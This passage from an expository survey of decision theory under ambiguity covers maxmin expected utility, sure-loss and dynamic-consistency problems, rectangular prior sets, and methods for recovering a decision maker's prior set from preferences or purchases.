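Adding an act can have the same effect as changing a payoff. In the version where f and g each pay 10, adding an act k that pays 8 in state 1 and 6 in state 2 changes the maxmin choice to a mixture with weight 5/6 on k and 1/6 on g, which pays 6.67 in either state. Only p = 1/3 supports this mixture, because k and g are equally good at that prior and f is worse. Adding k moves the supporting prior from 1/2 to 1/3, and no single prior makes both the old choice and the new one optimal.

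Changing the menu can change the single prior that would justify the choice, but it does not change how maxmin ranks any two acts. Each act has the same lowest expected utility whatever else is on offer, so adding a third act never reverses the chooser's preference between the other two.

### A sure loss

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the macroeconomist Christopher Sims argued that someone who applies the maxmin rule separately to each menu of options can make choices that fit no single prior, and can accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money, known as a *Dutch book*.

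Ellsberg's urn provides an example. Suppose utility is proportional to money, and a person holds two tickets, one that pays $100 if the ball is black and one that pays $100 if it is red or yellow. Together they always pay exactly $100. With the widest prior set, in which the probability b of black runs from 0 to 2/3, the lowest expected value is $0 for the black ticket and $33.33 for a red ticket. The person would therefore pay $30 to swap black for red. The lowest expected value is $33.33 for the red-or-yellow ticket and $66.67 for a black-or-yellow ticket, so the person would pay another $30 for that swap. The new tickets, red and black-or-yellow, also pay exactly $100 between them, so the person has spent $60 without changing the total payout.

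Sims traced the trouble to a violation of Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that a choice between two acts should not depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. Bets on red and black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Changing that shared payoff to $100 turns them into bets on red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, and the usual preference reverses. Sims expected most policymakers to change their behaviour once they saw such consequences, and he found no reason to recommend violating the principle deliberately.

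A defender of maxmin can reply that the person should have valued their total holdings, not each swap in isolation. The original pair of tickets is worth $100 for certain. After the first swap, the person would hold red and red-or-yellow, which pay $200 if the ball is red, $100 if it is yellow and nothing if it is black. The lowest expected value of this pair is $66.67, so a person who values their total holdings would refuse the swap, even without a fee. They don't need to foresee later offers. Each swap they accept raises the lowest expected value of their total holdings, so they cannot end up with less in every state than they had at the start. If they choose a plan for the whole sequence at once, they choose from a single menu of plans, and a single prior supports their plan whenever that menu is convex.

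Another reply is that nobody is offering these swaps. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe the maxmin rule as a game against a bookie, but add that in most practical situations no bookie is trying to make the agent suffer. The agent doesn't know which distribution in the set is correct, and prepares for the worst. This reply is weaker than the appeal to total holdings, because this kind of loss can occur without an opponent. For example, two departments of one organisation could each pay to avoid ambiguity when their exposures already cancelled out.

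### When news arrives

Counting total holdings prevents a sure loss only if C stays the same between offers. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) uses a version of Ellsberg's urn to show what can happen when C changes. Suppose b runs from 1/6 to 1/2. The person first compares red-or-yellow with black-or-yellow, and then learns whether the ball is yellow. The usual way to update a set of priors is *prior by prior*, applying Bayes' rule to each one.

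| Bet | Lowest chance of winning beforehand | Lowest chance after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/2, at b = 1/2 | 2/5, at b = 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3, at every b | 1/3, at b = 1/6 |

Before any news, the person prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. If they learn that the ball is not yellow, the choice is between red and black, and they prefer red. If they learn that it is yellow, both bets win. So they know from the start that red-or-yellow will look at least as good whatever they learn. Preferring black-or-yellow beforehand therefore violates *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that an act that will be at least as good after every possible piece of news is also at least as good beforehand.

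The reversal happens because yellow hedges against a shortage of black balls. Before the news, such a shortage does no harm, since it means more yellow balls. The news "not yellow" removes the hedge, so a shortage of black balls now lowers the chance of winning a bet on black. A person with a single prior would never reverse, because black-or-yellow is better before the news exactly when b exceeds 1/3, and black is better afterwards under the same condition.

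Someone who doesn't foresee the reversal can end up worse off than if they had done nothing, whichever ball is drawn. Starting with a $100 ticket on red-or-yellow, they would pay $10 to swap it for black-or-yellow. If they then learned that the ball wasn't yellow, they would pay $5 more to swap black for red. Keeping the original ticket would have left them $10 better off if the ball was yellow and $15 better off otherwise.

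Grünwald and Halpern explain such reversals by when the bookie, an imagined opponent, picks the distribution. In their example, a person has to predict whether Y is 0 or 1 and loses 1 for a wrong answer. Every prior in the set gives Y = 1 a probability of 2/3, but the priors allow any relationship between Y and a signal X. Before seeing X, the maxmin plan is to ignore it and predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. Once the person sees X, the probability that Y = 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the maxmin choice is to toss a fair coin, which is wrong half the time.

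The posterior that supports the coin toss is 1/2 after either signal. But a prior with a posterior of 1/2 after both signals would give Y = 1 a probability of 1/2, not 2/3. So no single prior in the set yields both worst-case posteriors.

If the bookie commits to a distribution before X appears, the original plan remains the right strategy afterwards, but if the bookie can choose after seeing X, the coin toss is right. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that these answers are not really inconsistent because they belong to different games. The game with early commitment seems to better describe an urn that someone filled yesterday, which favours keeping to the plan. A single prior can then justify the choices at both stages. In the urn example, b = 1/2 supports black-or-yellow beforehand and gives black a probability of 3/5 after "not yellow".

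People may also form a new prior set after the news instead of updating the old one. In an example from *The Price of Relearning* (2026), the probability of a good state initially lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A signal then arrives that is four times as likely in the good state as in the bad one. Updating prior by prior gives a range of about 0.63 to 0.90, but the person instead forms a new range of 0.7 to 0.9. A risky act pays 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and a safe act pays 0.3. The risky act's lowest expected payoff is 0.26 under the updated range and 0.4 under the new one. The person had planned to choose the safe act after this signal but now chooses the risky one, even though the new range lies entirely inside the updated one.

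### Rectangular prior sets

Epstein and Schneider identified the prior sets for which reversals cannot occur. Suppose the person will learn whether an event E has happened. Take any three priors m, p and q from C, and build a new prior that uses m for the chance of E, p for what follows if E happens, and q for what follows if it doesn't:

m(E) · p(· | E) + m(not E) · q(· | not E).

C is *rectangular* for this news if every prior built in this way is in C. Epstein and Schneider (2003) state the result for any number of stages. If every possible piece of news has positive probability and the person follows the maxmin rule at every stage, their preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if C is rectangular and they update C prior by prior.

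Rectangularity works because the person can take the minimum one stage at a time. They find an act's lowest value after each piece of news, then average these values using whichever of the possible probabilities of the news gives the lowest result. Since C contains every combination of these probabilities with the possible beliefs after each piece of news, some prior in C attains all these minima together. So if one act has a higher minimum than another after every piece of news, it also has a higher minimum beforehand.

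The urn's prior set is not rectangular for news about yellow. In each prior, the same b determines both the chance that the ball is not yellow, 1/3 + b, and the chance of black given "not yellow", b/(1/3 + b). The smallest rectangular set that contains C lets these two values of b differ, so the probability of red ranges from 1/5 to 5/9, even though the person knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The lowest value is now 4/9 for black-or-yellow and 1/2 for red-or-yellow, so the person prefers red-or-yellow both before and after the news. The larger set makes the person's choices consistent by reversing one that maxmin expected utility was meant to explain. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this reversal and conclude that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

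Rectangularity also depends on what the person will learn. If they will learn whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because red has the same probability under all its priors.

Epstein and Schneider find the condition more natural when people think about uncertainty one step at a time. In one of their examples, a quantity goes up or down by one unit each period, and the person has a range for the chance of a rise, say 0.4 to 0.6. The rectangular set lets this chance vary within the range from one period to the next, so the probability of a rise followed by a fall can be anything from 0.16 to 0.36. That suits someone who thinks conditions may change. But if the person believed the chance was unknown but the same every period, the probability of a rise and then a fall would lie between 0.24 and 0.25, and the rectangular set would greatly overstate their uncertainty.

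They address this problem by separating the set of probability laws a person considers possible from the set that represents the person's preferences. The second set can be larger because it includes the effects of planning by backward induction. This makes the model coherent, but a worst-case prior from the larger set may be one the person considers impossible.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) finds a similar enlargement in statistical decisions. A decision maker who waits for the data and then guards against the worst case can behave as if they had started with a prior set other than the one they stated. In one example, all the stated priors have a mean of zero, but the implied set includes priors with other means. In the limiting case, the implied set places no restriction on the mean.

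### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argued that such problems count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. Someone who makes those choices may let sunk costs affect later decisions or turn down free information, and most economists would call either behaviour irrational. A version of the paper appeared in a 2009 special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* on ambiguity aversion, with responses from other decision theorists.

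Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies with a closer analysis of their example about information. The version here is adapted to an urn with thirty red balls, a prize of 10 and the widest prior set. A person can choose immediately between a bet on red-or-yellow and a bet on black-or-yellow. Or they can first learn whether the ball is yellow, collect 10 if it is, and otherwise choose between red and black. A person who foresees their own later preferences knows they would choose red after "not yellow", which makes the procedure with information equivalent to red-or-yellow, worth 3.33. Choosing immediately secures black-or-yellow, worth 6.67, so they refuse the information.

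Siniscalchi argues that this person turns the information down because it comes with a later choice that they expect to make badly by their present standards, and they value commitment more than the information. They are not averse to information itself. If they could learn about yellow and also commit to choosing black, they would find the two procedures equally good.

This reply reflects a general trade-off among full freedom in modelling attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and *consequentialism*, which means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. A theory can fully have any two of these, but not all three. Epstein and Schneider restrict the permissible attitudes. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff drop consequentialism, so people carry out their plans, but their later preferences depend on the original plan and on options they have passed up. Siniscalchi drops dynamic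 consistency and assumes that people anticipate their later choices. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that failing to anticipate them is irrational, since it can lead to choices that are worse in every state.

Siniscalchi shows that refusing the information can be part of a coherent plan. But a person with a single prior would not need this commitment, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein can treat the need for it as the defect. Siniscalchi answers that if people still endorse their preferences after reflection, critics are only expressing preferences of their own. This answer does not defend the preferences of a policymaker who, on reflection, would rather not pay for commitment.

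Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing theories fail to justify Ellsberg's choices. Nehring proposes that a rational person should aim for robustness instead of trying to avoid ambiguity, and argues that robust choices depend on context and so may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. This argument defends context-dependent choice more than it defends maxmin expected utility, which gives each act the same value whatever other acts are available.

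### Errors in the prior set

All of these arguments take C as given, but the person might have the wrong set. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* uses "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which prior in a set is correct, and "misspecification" for the possibility that none of them is. The maxmin rule protects against ambiguity but offers no guarantee against misspecification.

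*Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024, revised 2025) shows how badly a maxmin choice can do when the true distribution lies just outside the set. Suppose a seller knows only that the median buyer values a good at $100. Charging $100 guarantees revenue of $50 per buyer, since at least half of buyers will pay the price, and no other pricing scheme guarantees as much. In the worst case, half of buyers value the good at exactly $100 and the rest at nothing. If the first half instead value it at $99.99, the seller sells nothing. A price of $90 guarantees only $45 per buyer, but that guarantee holds for any median of $90 or more.

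The $100 price is fragile because it is the best response to a worst-case prior that concentrates probability on exactly $100. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, in a broad class of design problems with payments, if the worst-case prior puts all its probability on finitely many points, the guarantee is either trivial or collapses at priors arbitrarily close to the set. If the seller instead knows the mean of buyers' valuations and an upper limit on their mean square, the worst-case prior spreads over an interval, the seller randomizes the price over the same interval, and the guarantee is robust to small errors. The problem also doesn't arise with the urn, because its states are distinct colours with known payoffs. If the highest probability of black is 0.51 instead of 0.50, the value of red-or-yellow falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

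For fragile cases, Ball and Kattwinkel recommend enlarging the set to include every prior within a fixed distance of the original set and finding the maxmin choice again. The new guarantee holds approximately even for priors just outside the larger set, and it changes continuously with the distance. The seller still has to decide how large an error to allow for.

They also warn against drawing general lessons from the maxmin solution for one particular set of priors. If an act is best under some prior q, it is also a maxmin choice for every set that contains q and no prior under which the act does worse than under q. An analyst who is free to pick the set can therefore present any such act as the robust choice.

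## Recovering the prior set from unambiguous preferences

An analyst has less freedom to pick a convenient prior set if the set comes from the decision maker's own preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that a maxmin chooser's preferences determine C, but it assumes that the person welcomes hedges. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci dropped that assumption in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2002; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, 2004) and recovered a set of priors from the preferences that hedging cannot reverse.

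A person *unambiguously prefers* f to g if the mixture λf + (1 − λ)h is at least as good as λg + (1 − λ)h for every act h and every λ in (0, 1]. In Ellsberg's urn with the widest prior set, a maxmin chooser prefers red to black because red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0. But mixing each bet half and half with a bet on yellow reverses the preference. The mixture of black and yellow is worth 1/3 whatever the urn holds, while the mixture of red and yellow is worth only 1/6 if there are no yellow balls. So the person does not unambiguously prefer red to black. They do unambiguously prefer black-or-yellow to red, because it is better under every prior in the set, and mixing both bets with the same third act cannot reverse that preference.

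In a 1996 talk, Klaus Nehring proposed looking for the largest part of a person's preferences that satisfies the independence axiom. This turns out to be the same as the unambiguous preference relation.

### A bet and its hedge

Suppose there are two states, the probability p of state 1 ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, and all payoffs are in utility. Let f be a bet that pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. A maxmin chooser values f at 0.2, so they choose f over a sure amount x when x is below 0.2 and choose x when it is above 0.2. These comparisons reveal only the lower end of the range. Mixing both options with another sure amount doesn't change the choice, because of certainty independence.

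Now let g pay 1 in state 2 and nothing in state 1, and mix f and x each half and half with g. The mixture of f and g pays 0.5 in either state. The mixture of x and g pays more in state 2, so its minimizing prior is p = 0.6, and it is worth x/2 + 0.2. The person prefers the mixture with f as long as x is below 0.6, so the switch now occurs at the upper end of the range for p.

At x = 0.4, for example, the person prefers the sure 0.4 to f, but prefers an equal mix of f and g to an equal mix of 0.4 and g. Because g pays less in state 1, f insures a person who holds some of g against that state, and they value f at the prior that makes state 1 most likely.

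The switching point depends on how much of g goes into the two mixtures:

| Share of g in both mixtures | Sure amount at which the preference switches |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| 1/5 | 0.30 |
| 1/3 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | 0.60 |
| 3/4 | 0.60 |

If g makes up less than half of the mixture, the hedge is only partial and the switch comes too early. Increasing g's share beyond half has no further effect.

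An observer who already knew that the person followed the maxmin rule could skip the mixtures. Under that rule, valuing g at 0.4 means that the lower probability of state 2 is 0.4, so the upper probability of state 1 is 0.6. The mixing test doesn't require knowing the rule. Suppose someone has the same range of priors but judges each act by its highest expected utility. They value f at 0.6 when comparing it with sure amounts. When half of each option is g, they switch at 0.2, because the mixture of x and g is worth x/2 + 0.4 to them. The test gives 0.2 and 0.6 for both people, but in opposite orders.

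### Agreement among all the priors

The example illustrates a general theorem. Suppose a person's preferences satisfy all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except possibly uncertainty aversion. Ghirardato and colleagues prove that there is then exactly one nonempty, closed, convex set of priors such that

the person unambiguously prefers f to g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in the set.

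With finitely many states, the proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Unambiguous preference satisfies the independence axiom. If someone mixes f with h and then mixes the result with k, they still have a mixture of f with a single third act, which is a blend of h and k. The same blend goes with g. A preference that survives every mixture therefore also survives a second round of mixing.
2. It follows that only the difference d = u(f) − u(g), taken state by state, matters. Let K be the set of differences for which the person unambiguously prefers f to g. Adding two members of K, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another member. K is closed because preferences are continuous, and it contains every d with no negative entries because preferences are monotonic.
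3. K is therefore a closed convex cone, and a separation theorem describes any such cone by a list of conditions of the form Σ w(s)d(s) ≥ 0. None of the weights w(s) can be negative, since K contains every d with no negative entries. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights of each condition are a prior. The set consists of all the priors under which every d in K has a nonnegative expected value.
4. If another closed convex set lacked one of these priors, some d would have a nonnegative expected value under every prior in the other set and a negative one under the missing prior. The two sets would then imply different unambiguous preferences, so only one set can be right.

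When the person is a maxmin chooser, this set is Gilboa and Schmeidler's C. To see why, we can write acts as utilities and let V(f) be the value of f. The person unambiguously prefers f to a sure amount x when V(f + k) − V(k) is at least x for every act k, where k is the third act scaled to reflect its share of the mixture. The largest such x is therefore the lowest value of V(f + k) − V(k) over all k. By the theorem, it is also the lowest expected utility of f over the recovered set.

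For a maxmin chooser, V(f + k) is at least V(f) + V(k), so V(f + k) − V(k) is never below V(f). It equals V(f) when k is zero, so V(f) is its minimum over all k. The recovered set therefore gives every act the same lowest expected utility as C does. Two closed convex sets of priors that give every act the same lowest expected utility are equal, so the recovered set is C.

Likewise, the highest value of V(f + k) − V(k) over all k is the highest expected utility of f over the set of priors. For a maxmin chooser, the difference reaches this value at k = −f, a perfect hedge that cancels f in every state. In the example, the bet on state 2 is −f plus a constant, so one mixture was enough to find 0.6.

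Ghirardato and colleagues also show that requiring dynamic consistency only of unambiguous preferences is equivalent to updating the set prior by prior, as long as preferences after news arrives satisfy the same axioms. The reversal in Epstein and Schneider's version of the urn does not violate this requirement, since the initial preference for black-or-yellow was not unambiguous. The priors with few black balls favoured red-or-yellow.

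### Priors as slopes

If an expected-utility maximizer's payoff in state 1 rises by a small amount ε, the value of the act rises by pε, where p is the probability of state 1. An observer could therefore find p by dividing the rise in value by ε.

For the maxmin chooser with p between 0.2 and 0.6, the slope depends on which state pays more. Let an act pay a in state 1 and b in state 2. Then

V(a, b) = 0.2a + 0.8b if a ≥ b, and 0.6a + 0.4b if a ≤ b.

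An extra unit in state 1 adds 0.2 to V when state 1 pays more than state 2, and 0.6 when state 2 pays more. In general, if an act has only one minimizing prior, that prior's probabilities are the slopes of V at that act.

When a and b are equal, V has a kink: raising a by ε adds 0.2ε, but lowering it by ε subtracts 0.6ε. Every prior from 0.2 to 0.6 is a minimizing prior for a constant act. Each defines a linear function that touches V there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The set of such functions is called the *superdifferential*, and at a constant act it is the whole of C.

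If the person doesn't always welcome hedges, V may have no such linear functions at a kink. Ghirardato and colleagues therefore use Frank Clarke's generalized derivative, the *Clarke differential*. With finitely many states, the Clarke differential at a point consists of the limits of the slopes at nearby smooth points, along with all weighted averages of those limits. The recovered set is the Clarke differential of V at the act with utility zero in every state. It is also the smallest closed convex set that contains the slopes at all smooth points. For someone who judges acts by their highest expected utility, the slopes 0.2 and 0.6 swap acts compared with the maxmin case, but the recovered set still runs from 0.2 to 0.6.

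This makes C easy to compute for some models. Choquet expected utility assigns weights to events, and its V is linear among acts that rank the states in the same order from best to worst. Each order gives one prior, in which a state's probability is the increase in weight when that state is added to the states ranked above it. For the urn with the widest prior set, let each event's weight be its lowest probability in that set. The three colours have six possible orders, but these give only two priors, one with no black balls and one with no yellow balls. C consists of all weighted averages of these two priors.

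### Priors that matter near a particular act

The slopes at an act show which priors matter for small changes to that act. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2012), in *Ambiguity in the Small and in the Large*, call f a better deviation than g near h if moving a little way towards f is at least as good as moving the same distance towards g, whether one starts from h or from any act close to it. Under a regularity condition, they prove that these comparisons identify the Clarke differential at h, rescaled so that its members are probabilities. If f and g have equal expected utility under some of these probabilities, f may narrowly fail the test, so the result applies after making f slightly better and g slightly worse.

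In the two-state example, the only local prior near f, the bet on state 1, is p = 0.2, and the only one near the bet on state 2 is p = 0.6. A person holding the bet on state 2 would therefore rather add a little of f than a little of a sure 0.5, while a person holding f would rather add the sure 0.5. Near a sure amount, every prior in C is a local prior.

The recovered set is the smallest closed convex set that contains the local priors at all acts except those at the edge of the range of payoffs. This result requires neither uncertainty aversion nor certainty independence, so it covers many models that the 2004 construction did not. *A more robust definition of multiple priors* (Ghirardato and Siniscalchi 2009), an earlier working paper, works out several of these. In one, a person considers two candidate distributions equally likely, one giving state 1 a probability of 1/4 and the other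 3/4, and applies a further curved function to the expected utility under each. If this function has constant relative risk aversion of 2, the recovered probabilities of state 1 run from 0.30 to 0.70. With a coefficient of 3, they run from about 0.27 to 0.73. With constant absolute risk aversion, they cover the full range from 0.25 to 0.75 whatever the coefficient. Attitudes can therefore affect the recovered set even when the candidate distributions stay the same, which is one reason for the dispute over what the set measures.

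A set that covers every act can also give a misleading picture of typical choices. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi describe a person who values an act that pays a in one state and b in the other at the larger of (a + b)/2 and ε + min(a, b), for some small positive ε. If the payoffs differ by more than 2ε, this person behaves as though each state had probability 1/2. If they differ by less, the person considers only the worse payoff. The recovered set contains every prior, although a single prior explains nearly all the person's choices. This can't happen with maxmin expected utility, because multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves its rankings unchanged.

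Local priors also explain when people trade. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed in 1992 that an ambiguity-averse investor with sure wealth neither buys nor sells an asset if its price is within a certain range. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi explain that this range runs from the lowest to the highest expected return under the local priors at sure wealth. The maxmin chooser in the example would buy f below 0.2, sell it short above 0.6, and do nothing in between, so an observer could find both ends of C from ordinary trades. But if the person already held a bet on state 2, the range would shrink to the single price 0.6 for small trades, so the observer must know what the person holds.

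### Incomplete preferences

Unambiguous preference leaves many pairs of acts unranked. In the example, the person does not unambiguously prefer f to a sure 0.4, or a sure 0.4 to f. Bewley started from this kind of incompleteness in *Knightian Decision Theory*, a 1986 discussion paper. He dropped the axiom that a person can rank any two acts and added an assumption of inertia, that people keep the status quo unless they prefer something else to it. Economists now use the term *Bewley preferences* for rankings in which one act is at least as good as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in a set.

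Bewley preferences and maxmin preferences can share a prior set and still lead to different behaviour. Suppose someone owns f and is offered 0.4 for it. A person with Bewley preferences and inertia keeps f, because it is worth more than 0.4 under some priors, and sells only for more than 0.6. A maxmin chooser values f at 0.2 and accepts. If both start without f, neither pays 0.4 for it. An observer could find both ends of the Bewley person's set from their buying and selling prices, but would get 0.2 for both prices from the maxmin chooser. Karni and Vierø (2021) designed incentive-compatible ways to measure how incomplete a person's preferences are, and how much of that comes from incomplete beliefs.

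*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) connects the two kinds of preference by modelling one person who has both. A choice is *objectively rational* if the person can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong. The objective ranking may be incomplete, but the subjective one ranks every pair, because the person eventually has to decide.

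Gilboa and colleagues require independence only of the objective ranking. An argument that f is at least as good as g still holds when both acts are mixed in the same way with any third act. But someone who knows nothing about two states may consider bets on them equally good and still prefer a mixture of the two bets to either one. Gilboa and colleagues do not consider this violation of independence irrational.

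Two conditions link the rankings. *Consistency* requires every objective preference to be a subjective one too. *Caution* applies when there is no objective case that an uncertain act is at least as good as a sure amount, and requires the sure amount to be subjectively at least as good. If the objective ranking requires agreement among all priors in a set C, these conditions determine the subjective value of every act:

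- The objective ranking puts an act at least level with a sure amount equal to its lowest expected utility over C. By consistency, its subjective value cannot be lower than that amount.
- Suppose its subjective value were higher. Some sure amount would lie between the two figures, and at least one prior in C would value the act below that amount. Caution would then make the sure amount at least as good as the act, which contradicts the higher subjective value.

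The subjective ranking is therefore maxmin expected utility over the same C. The proof doesn't assume uncertainty aversion, which follows from caution.

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that caution is a demanding condition. Without it, a maxmin chooser may use a smaller set of priors than the one that represents the objective ranking. In the extreme case, a person with evidence that p lies between 0.2 and 0.6 settles on 0.4 and maximizes expected utility. The construction from unambiguous preferences recovers only 0.4, because this person never violates independence. Ghirardato and colleagues accept this limitation because they aim to model only the ambiguity that affects behaviour. To recover the wider range, an observer would also need to know which choices the person considers provably right.

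### Plausible priors

In the two-state example, the priors 0.2 and 0.6 each determine the value of a class of acts, but 0.4 is never the only minimizing prior. Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, proposed a stricter test that identifies priors one at a time. A prior is *plausible* if there is a convex collection of acts, including all the constant acts, on which the person's choices maximize expected utility under that prior and no other.

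In the urn example, the probability b of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. When choosing among acts that pay at least as much on black as on yellow, the person always uses b = 1/6, and no other prior fits those choices. When choosing among acts that pay at least as much on yellow as on black, only b = 1/2 fits. These are the two plausible priors, and C consists of their weighted averages.

Siniscalchi introduced this definition because the same preferences can have several representations. This person's choices also fit a rule that uses the full range of b from 0 to 2/3 and gives weight 3/4 to an act's lowest expected utility and 1/4 to its highest. A bet on black, for example, is worth 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 under this rule, the same value as before. In an online appendix, Siniscalchi constructs infinitely many equivalent representations for any maxmin or Bewley preferences. The plausible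 priors are the same under all of them because they are defined only in terms of choices.

Ghirardato and Siniscalchi select a set differently, by taking the smallest closed convex set for which agreement among its priors always settles the person's preference. The full range from 0 to 2/3 meets this condition, but the smallest range that does is from 1/6 to 1/2. This is also the set recovered from unambiguous preferences.

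Plausible priors do not always exist. A maxmin chooser's preferences satisfy Siniscalchi's axioms only if the prior set C consists of all weighted averages of finitely many priors, in which case the corners of C are the plausible priors. With three states, C could instead be a round disc. Each direction in which payoffs can vary would then have its own minimizing prior on the edge of the disc, and the person would maximize expected utility only among acts whose utilities are rescaled or shifted versions of each other. Many priors fit those choices equally well, so none is plausible, although unambiguous preferences still identify the disc.

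Siniscalchi describes how to elicit a plausible prior when one exists. An observer starts with an act well inside the collection where the prior applies and mixes in a small share of a bet on some event. The observer then replaces the bet with a lottery with known odds and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent between the two mixtures. Those odds are the event's probability under that prior. In the two-state example, the observer could start with the bet on state 2 and mix in 10 percent of f. The mixture pays 0.1 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2, and is worth 0.42. Replacing f with a sure 0.6 gives the same value, so the prior is p = 0.6. Siniscalchi treats the procedure as a thought experiment because an observer would first have to find a suitable starting act for each prior.

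### How many comparisons recovery takes

A single reversal shows that a preference is not unambiguous. To show that a preference is unambiguous, an observer who knows nothing else about the person would have to check every third act and every proportion, which no finite number of comparisons can do. An observer who knows that the person follows the maxmin rule has much less to check.

With two states, C is an interval and the observer needs only two switching points. The first comes from comparing f with sure amounts, and the second from the same comparison with half of each option replaced by g. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range in which a switching point might lie. Seven answers narrow it to less than 0.01, so fourteen locate both ends of C to that precision.

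With three states, each prior is a point in a triangle. An observer who finds the value V(f) of an act f can rule out every prior under which the expected utility of f is lower than V(f). This cuts the triangle along a straight line. If the prior set C is a polygon with k sides, k acts are enough to recover it, but the observer has to know which ones to use. If C is a disc, no finite number of acts recovers it exactly. Twelve evenly spaced cuts leave a twelve-sided figure whose corners are about 3.5 percent further from the centre than the edge of the disc.

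Bets on events are not always enough to recover the prior set. They are not enough in the earlier example, where the person knows only that the second state is at least twice as probable as the third. An act with utility 0 in the first state, 1 in the second and −2 in the third is enough, because its lowest expected utility is 0, which rules out exactly the priors that violate the condition. Under Choquet expected utility, bets on events are sufficient. With n states, the observer needs the values of 2ⁿ − 2 bets, which is 6 for three states and 1,022 for ten.

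If the range of prizes is rich enough, an experimenter can construct the mixtures from ordinary prizes, giving each act the required intermediate utility in every state. This avoids using a coin, whose timing is open to dispute. The third act must vary in expected utility across the priors in C. Ghirardato and colleagues call an act *crisp* if all the priors give it the same expected utility. Mixing with a crisp act never provides a hedge, so it reveals nothing new.

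The method also assumes that people satisfy independence when the odds are known. Many don't, and the recovered set will then be too large, because the method attributes every violation of independence to ambiguity. Paying participants for one randomly selected answer can make the recovered set too small, because some people treat random payment as a hedge, as in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues. A participant who does this while answering questions about both f and g may report values closer to those of someone with a single prior.

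## What a finite record of choices reveals about the prior set

Recovering C from complete preferences requires knowing how a person would rank every act. A few purchases reveal less, but they still limit what C can be. *Testing theories of financial decision making* (Chambers, Echenique and Saito, 2016) presents a test of whether a list of purchases fits the maxmin rule, and the reasoning behind the test also gives these limits.

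In this setting, a buyer chooses a bundle of *state-contingent claims*. There is one claim for each state, and it pays $1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. The bundle (2, 10) pays $2 in state 1 and $10 in state 2. The observer sees the prices and the chosen bundle, and knows that the buyer could have bought any bundle that cost no more. The buyer is risk neutral, so utility is proportional to money.

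### Prices as minimizing priors

Dividing each price by the sum of the prices gives numbers that add up to 1, as probabilities do. At these *normalized prices* π, a bundle x costs π·x, the sum over all states of price times payoff. This cost is also the expected payoff of x for someone whose prior is π.

If a maxmin buyer chooses x at normalized prices π, then π is a minimizing prior for x:

1. The buyer could have spent the same money on a sure payoff of π·x. They chose x, so its lowest expected payoff must be at least π·x. Every prior in C therefore gives x an expected payoff of at least π·x.
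2. Suppose π were outside C. A separation theorem would then provide a trade that costs nothing at these prices and has a positive expected payoff under every prior in C. Adding a little of this trade to x would raise its lowest expected payoff for free, so the buyer would not have settled for x. So π belongs to C.

The second step assumes that the buyer can make the trade. Chambers and colleagues guarantee this by letting the buyer owe money in some states. If payoffs cannot be negative, the step still works for any bundle that pays something in every state.

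The normalized prices are also a supporting prior, because no affordable bundle has a higher expected payoff than x under them. The minimax theorem implies that such a prior exists, since a budget is a convex menu.

The test follows directly. Let the buyer choose x₁ at π₁, x₂ at π₂, and so on. All the normalized prices belong to C, and each bundle has its lowest expected payoff at its own prices, so

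π_k·x_k ≤ π_l·x_k for every pair of purchases k and l.

Chambers and colleagues prove that a list of purchases fits risk-neutral maxmin if and only if each chosen bundle costs least at its own normalized prices. To show that this condition is sufficient, they take the prior set C to be the *convex hull* of the normalized prices, meaning the set of all their weighted averages.

Other prior sets may fit the same purchases, but any set C that fits them must contain the convex hull of the normalized prices and can't contain any prior under which a chosen bundle's expected payoff is below its normalized cost. Every closed convex set between these bounds fits the purchases, because each chosen bundle's lowest expected payoff then equals its normalized cost, and no affordable alternative can have a higher one.

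### Two purchases

With two states, a prior is again a single number p, the probability of state 1.

| Bundle | Normalized price of state 1 | Cost | Expected payoff | Condition on every prior in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 10) | 0.5 | 6 | 10 − 8p | p ≤ 0.5 |
| (9, 4) | 0.3 | 5.5 | 4 + 5p | p ≥ 0.3 |
| (5, 5) | 0.4 | 5 | 5 | none |

The purchase of (2, 10) shows that the highest value in C is 0.5, and the purchase of (9, 4) shows that the lowest is 0.3. Together they imply that C is the range from 0.3 to 0.5.

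If the observer saw only the purchase of (2, 10), the lower end of C could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The buyer might even have the single prior 0.5. The sure bundle (5, 5) shows that 0.4 belongs to C but does not reveal where C ends, because its expected payoff is 5 under every prior.

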